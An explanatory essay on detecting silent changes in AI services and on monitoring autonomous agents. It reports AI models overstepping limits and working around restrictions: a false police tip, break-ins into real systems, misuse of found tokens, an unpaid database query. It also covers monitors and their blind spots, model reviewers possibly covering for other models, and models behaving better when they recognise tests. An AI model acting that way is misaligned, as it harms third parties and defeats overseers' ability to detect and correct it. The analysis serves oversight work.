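Customers often can't rely on the provider to tell them what has changed. In October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced a possible problem without specifying what had got worse. A month later, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) used "degraded performance" to mean an increase in failed requests, which doesn't measure the quality of the answers that did arrive. People who work with a model directly may notice poor answers, but a Reddit user quoted by InfoQ warned that in automated systems such errors can stay hidden until several steps later.

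The most direct check is a fixed test set. The customer saves typical requests with their correct answers, regularly sends the requests to the service, and scores the results. The scoring should process the answers the same way the customer's software does. In the GPT-4 example, running the code as it arrived would have revealed the broken format, and running it again without the formatting marks would have shown that the programs were fine.

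Counting how many answers have changed also helps. On a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers were different. Some new errors had replaced old ones. Someone must also keep the correct answers up to date, or the test will keep giving models credit for outdated answers.

Frequent testing can be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A large company can easily afford that, but it is a lot for a volunteer who wants to monitor hundreds of services. Small test sets are cheaper, but they miss small drops in performance, as Stanford's sets of 100 patients did.

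### Testing for any change at all

Another approach is to test whether the service still gives the same range of answers, whether or not they are correct. This needs no labels. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers to the same prompts, for example from last month and today. They define the similarity of two answers as the number of positions at which both have the same token, and calculate:

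difference = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the service hasn't changed, all three averages should be about equal and the difference about zero. If two answers from the same set match at 12 positions on average but answers from different sets match at only 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. This is a version of the MMD test used on chest X-rays, and random shuffling again shows whether the difference could be due to chance.

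With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% at a false alarm rate of 5%. It had to detect compressed models and models that put a hidden watermark in their text. It was much worse at detecting the mildest compression, which stores each of the model's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Meta publishes these models, so the researchers could run the originals themselves for comparison. Eleven of the 31 services gave different answers from the originals, and each audit cost less than $1. Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. If a developer doesn't publish its model, as with Claude, customers can compare the service only with past answers they have saved.

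Cheaper tests use less text. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every possible token a probability, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. In a 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and compare the average log probabilities from two periods. They use averages because the values vary slightly between requests even when the model is the same.

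Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported these values. In the 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues do without these values by looking for prompts for which two possible first tokens are equally or almost equally likely. When the service is set to choose the most likely token, such a prompt sometimes produces one of the two and sometimes the other. A small change to the model breaks the tie, so only one of the tokens appears. The test sends five such prompts three times each. If the model has not changed and each token appears half the time, the three replies to a prompt will all be the same a quarter of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

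The table compares the methods on models that the researchers had deliberately altered, some very slightly. AUROC here measures how well a test separates altered models from unaltered ones.

| Test | What the service must provide | AUROC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' comparison of answers | Answers | 0.67 | $146 |
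| Log probabilities | Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Tied prompts | Answers with randomness turned off | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the other three because it comes from the later paper, which used more models and a wider range of alterations. The costs in those three rows cover one reply per prompt each hour, and those tests compared ten replies per prompt from each version.

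These tests suggest that services change fairly often without notice. In the 2025 paper, the researchers monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. None of OpenAI's 19 services changed detectably, although the average rate would predict about six changes. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details, and two did not reply. The tied-prompt test found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. Together AI's public record of changes confirmed one of them, the swap of the Mistral model.

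A detected change isn't necessarily harmful. In Gao and colleagues' tests on programming problems, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in how far accuracy differed. The tests should also flag an update that improves a service. The cheapest methods check only the first token, so they could miss a change that mainly shortens long answers. Providers' rules can also make single-token tests more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models for customers using OpenRouter. A cheap test is therefore most useful as a signal to run the fixed test set ahead of schedule.

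None of these tests would have revealed the Claude Code problems if a customer had run them on Anthropic's API, because the API never changed. The customer would have had to test Claude Code itself, using the same settings and habits as the customer's own programmers. The test would have had to include a few hundred real tasks with known solutions, with some sessions left idle for more than an hour before continuing.

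## How would monitoring have to change for AI agents that act on their own?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as running code or using websites. For example, a programmer can ask Claude Code to fix a bug and come back an hour later, when it may have read 50 files, changed six and run the tests. Monitoring methods that suit hospital risk scores and loan models are poorly suited to this kind of work.

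A breast-screening model has a single task, so its operator can decide once what counts as an error. An agent may draft a letter and then search a database, and an error means something different in each task. The operator also has to label the agent's actions as well as its results. If a user asks for a table of figures and the agent gets them with somebody else's password, a label that covers only the table would count the task as a success. To label the actions, someone has to read the transcript, the record of everything the agent read, wrote and did.

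Drift tests compare today's inputs with those at release. Agents have no stable mix of inputs to use as a baseline, because users keep finding new uses for them and each action affects what the agent reads next. An alarm set to detect any change would go off constantly, as Solozobov's monitors did on the loan data from 2012 onwards.

The biggest difference is that an agent's error, such as deleting the wrong file or sending a wrong message, takes effect without a person acting on it. A wrong sepsis score affects a patient only if a nurse or doctor acts on it, so they have a chance to catch the error first. An agent's operator has to block some actions before they happen and find errors among the rest soon enough to limit the damage.

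### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page didn't describe a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

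The model's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive. They didn't rule out submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). A monitor that checked only whether the model had followed its instructions might well have passed this run.

The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7, according to the police department. The department's website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the site's records only after Anthropic's call.

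Most of the delay probably came from the order in which Anthropic searched its transcripts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that staff started with cybersecurity tests, in which a model deliberately attacks a practice system and should have no internet access. They then widened the search to other runs that could have reached the internet, looking first for serious incidents and then for milder ones. A letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, dates the start of the review to July 23, five days after the tip. The search therefore took more than nine weeks to reach this incident.

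Looking for the worst cases first was sensible, since the review found break-ins to real organisations' computers. But the delay also shows that Anthropic depended on a search of old records to find the tip, because no live check had stopped the form or led anyone to investigate. Another nine days passed before the police heard about it. Anthropic says it told them on October 8, as soon as its technical review was complete.

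Anthropic disclosed the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case, a model exploited a flaw in a university's server to run its own commands there. In another, a model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The company considers the tip different, and thinks the model was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone.

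Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable" and told the company to strengthen its safeguards. Both positions are reasonable. The tip wasted no detective's time, but that was because the police website marked it as spam, not because of anything Anthropic did. A more convincing tip might have reached a detective, or a victim's family.

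Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has moved some tests offline and stopped others. It is also moving its internal agents to central systems with stronger containment and changing how it trains its models. According to Bot Mutiny, a new tool blocked every case in the report when staff tried it on them. This is weak evidence that the tool would block new cases, because Anthropic presumably knew about these when it built it. As Rijo points out, the company did not say how many incidents it had found or how many transcripts it had reviewed, so outsiders cannot work out how common the incidents are.

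Nothing suggests that Claude Haiku 4.5 had got worse by July. Nobody had measured how often it submitted false information before then, and it might have done the same on its first day. This was a failure to notice the problem, as with Epic's sepsis model at Michigan.

### Ten harmful runs in a million

Suppose agents carry out a million runs a day, where a run is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and 10 of those runs are harmful. An automatic monitor that catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would catch 9 harmful runs and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one alert in 1,100 would be for a harmful run. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 834 hours, or about 104 people working eight-hour days.

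Lowering the false alarm rate would help far more than raising the catch rate, because a perfect catch rate would add only one real alert. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 111,000.

The operator could ignore the monitor and check runs at random instead. Suppose it wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 run in 100,000 is harmful. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of finding no harmful runs in a random sample of n would be (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 300,000, so the operator has to review about 300,000 runs and find none harmful. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one person. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful runs, the number doubles to 600,000. At a million runs a day, a rate just below 1 in 100,000 still allows nearly 10 harmful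 runs a day.

Changes over time are just as hard to detect. If the number of harmful runs doubles from 10 to 20 a day, the monitor raises 9 more alerts. The daily count of false alarms varies by about 100 either way by chance, so the increase would not be visible in a chart of alerts. Checking 1,000 random runs a day would turn up a harmful one about every 100 days before the change and every 50 days after it. An operator who checked every alert would see confirmed cases rise from about 9 a day to 18, which would be noticeable within a day or two. For rare harms, then, the operator can notice degradation only if it has the capacity to check the false alarms too.

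Ten in a million is an invented rate, but published figures aren't far from it. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's own testing of its model Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in under 0.01% of completions (single responses), or 100 in a million, and being clearly dishonest in under 0.0002%, or 2 in a million. The true rates could be higher, since the monitoring may have missed some cases.

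In one set of tests, the rate was thousands of times higher than in ordinary monitoring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses these tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and the tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

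An average over all runs is therefore a poor measure of the risk in any particular kind of work. It makes more sense to review a large share of the runs in which an agent has internet access, passwords or permission to attack a system, and a small random share of the rest. The random share matters because the police tip came from a task that nobody would have listed as dangerous.

### Tasks with hundreds of steps

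The rates for single responses also understate the risk of long tasks. If each of 200 steps independently has a 0.01% chance of breaking a restriction, about 2% of tasks will contain at least one such step (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰). The steps are probably not independent, because an agent that meets an obstacle may try several ways around it. That would concentrate the incidents in fewer tasks.

Some harm is visible only across several steps. Bot Mutiny describes a run in which Claude Mythos 5 opened the settings file for a local government's property map, found access tokens that still worked, and used them to query the map's server directly. Agents routinely read settings files and send requests with tokens, so to recognise the problem, a monitor has to connect the request with where the token came from, which could be 40 steps earlier. A monitor that reads the whole transcript can make that connection,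 but if it waits until the run ends, the request has already been sent.

A live monitor checks an agent's actions before they run, which avoids the delay of reviewing them afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly getting internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. False alarms do more harm here because each one stops legitimate work. If a monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, 87% of 200-step tasks will end early. To keep that to 1% of tasks, it can block only about one harmless action in 20,000.

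Live blocking suits a short list of actions that are rarely legitimate, such as reaching the internet from a test that should be offline. It suits web forms much less, because agents fill in thousands of harmless ones, and a rule strict enough to stop the murder tip might also stop agents from booking a table. Operators could instead require a person's approval for certain kinds of form. That would restore the pause in which someone can catch an error, but people who approve 50 harmless forms a day may stop reading them.

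### Models that review other models

People can't read a million transcripts a day, so operators have other AI models read them. The largest published example is Anthropic's search for break-ins by Claude, which went wrong once before it worked. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first had an agent search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The agent found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems.

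The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also turned out to have internet access. Staff came across them in August, while preparing material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, covering much more than cybersecurity. A first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

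The two stages made the job possible, since people would have needed about 380 working years to read the 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each. But finding four known incidents again is a modest test of the scan. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and staff who already knew about the four may have designed the search with them in mind. The search was also for break-ins, so it wasn't designed to find incidents like the police tip, even if that transcript was among the 481 million.

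Layered review works best when the layers make different mistakes. The table continues the example of a million runs, 10 of them harmful, and adds a second monitor that keeps 90% of the real alerts it receives.

| Who reads what | Runs to read | Harmful runs among them | Hours at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 1,000,000 | 10 | 83,333 |
| People read what one monitor flags | 10,009 | 9 | 834 |
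| Second monitor wrongly keeps 1% of false alarms | 108 | 8 | 9 |
| Second monitor wrongly keeps 20% of false alarms | 2,008 | 8 | 167 |

One person could nearly handle the third row in a day, while the fourth needs about 20 people. The last row shows what might happen if both monitors were similar models and wrongly flagged the same harmless runs. Similar monitors would also tend to miss the same harmful runs. An operator is therefore likely to do better with a simple rule, such as a search for web addresses, followed by a language model than with two language models from the same family.

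Another worry is that a reviewer similar to the agent might protect it. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes simulated work in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript, and lists protecting another model as a possible motive. These constructed scenarios can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. The scan of 481 million transcripts used Claude to report on Claude, so it would be worth having people, or a different company's model, check a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared.

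Other layers of monitoring don't depend on reading every transcript. A risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 lists automated after-the-fact review of its staff's Claude Code use, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring, ways for outside users to report problems, and what staff notice in their own work. One layer may catch a harmful change that another misses, as long as they are all connected to the right systems. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps.

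Summaries across many runs can reveal problems that no single run shows. A model writes a line or two about each run, software groups similar lines, and a person reads a description of each group. Suppose 400 agents each send one believable tip to a police force. No single tip looks alarming, but a group called "sends witness statements to police websites" would. This method can miss a single event, however. One false tip among a million runs would probably end up in a large group called "fills in web forms", and nobody would look at it again.

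A monitor could also read a model's internal activity, the numbers it calculates between receiving a text and writing a reply. In principle, this could reveal an aim that the model never puts into words. It might not have helped with the police tip, though. If Anthropic is right that the model was only producing example content, there was no intention to deceive for a monitor to detect.

### Outsiders often noticed first

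Anthropic's first review began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to the letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. The letter includes this as a criticism, since the earliest incident known at the time dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. But the timing is also the best evidence that shared incident reports work. If OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, as seems likely, it led Anthropic to find three break-ins it had missed.

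Outsiders contributed to other discoveries too. Staff found the fourth break-in while preparing transcripts for METR. The operator of the link shortener da.gd contacted Anthropic after Claude had used such services to get around limits on fetching web pages. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key to its models and were using it for work nobody had assigned. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, but the route had been open for several weeks.

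This fits the pattern with Claude Code and ChatGPT, where users' complaints helped reveal problems that tests had missed. Relying on complaints can't keep working for agents without some changes, because the people agents affect often don't know an agent was involved. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for 81 days. If agents identified themselves to the websites they use, a site's owner could at least report a strange visit to the right company.

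Incident reports would also be more useful if companies stated how many runs they searched, how they searched them, how many incidents they found and how long each went unnoticed. Others could then estimate an incident rate and compare it with their own. Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons to omit names, but they don't apply to the number of runs.

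### When the monitor itself gets worse

A monitor is also a deployed model, and it can degrade for the same reasons as any other. The agents it watches get new versions, users give them new tasks, and somebody edits the monitor's instructions. If its catch rate falls from 90% to 60% while the agents misbehave as often as before, confirmed incidents fall by a third, and the operator may conclude that the agents have improved.

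A monitor can also fail because it is switched off. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were not running on 133 million chats with contractors who gave feedback on its models. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logs, so there was no record of what the filters would have caught. Anthropic had not considered the platforms the contractors used a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

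The simplest safeguard is for the operator to add known harmful transcripts to the stream, without telling the reviewers which ones they are, and count how many the monitor flags. By the NIST sample-size formula, about 70 planted cases are enough to reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%. One planted message a day on each platform would have shown within a day that the filters were off. Planting cases also takes much less work than finding real ones. If 10 runs in a million are harmful, the operator would need a random sample of about 7 million runs to find 70.

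Planted cases only measure how well a monitor catches the kinds of harm that somebody has thought of. Before July 2026, few people would have thought to plant a false murder tip. Prediction-powered correction, which uses a few true labels to correct another model's bias, doesn't solve this problem either, because a few hundred runs chosen at random for labeling would almost never include a harmful one. The operator has to keep adding new kinds of cases from its own incidents and other companies' reports. It should also test every new version of the monitor on an old set of cases, since an update that catches more of one kind of harm may miss more of another.

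### Tests that a model can recognise

Tests before release reduce the need for this monitoring only if agents behave the same way in tests and in real use. A model may recognise a test from its artificial names or unusually convenient files, and behave better as a result. Suppose 1 real run in 100,000 is harmful, and the model recognises 90% of tests and does no harm in those. Then only 1 test run in a million is harmful, and an operator who does 300,000 test runs has about a three in four chance of seeing no harm. The sample-size calculation is correct for test runs but doesn't apply to real ones.

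Agents can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In the four break-ins that Anthropic reported, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Its task was to attack the systems it found. A model that is careful in the real world may be less careful when told that its environment is simulated, so operators have to check a test environment's connections without relying on the model.

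Reviewing real runs avoids the problem of tests that agents can recognise, but it means reading people's work. Transcripts can contain medical letters, unpublished accounts and private messages, and a random sample of 300,000 would include many of these. If a model reads the transcripts first, fewer people see the private material. Summarising transcripts in groups reduces that number further, although a careless summary of a small group can still identify someone. Privacy law and customers' contracts, which the NIST workshops listed among the obstacles to sharing information, can also limit what an operator may keep.

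Deleting transcripts early saves money as well as protecting privacy, since long transcripts are expensive to store and reread. But a late search can find only what the operator has kept. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 60 days, it would never have found the police tip. The EU's AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for six months. That would have been long enough to find the tip, but perhaps not the January break-in, which staff found in August at the earliest.
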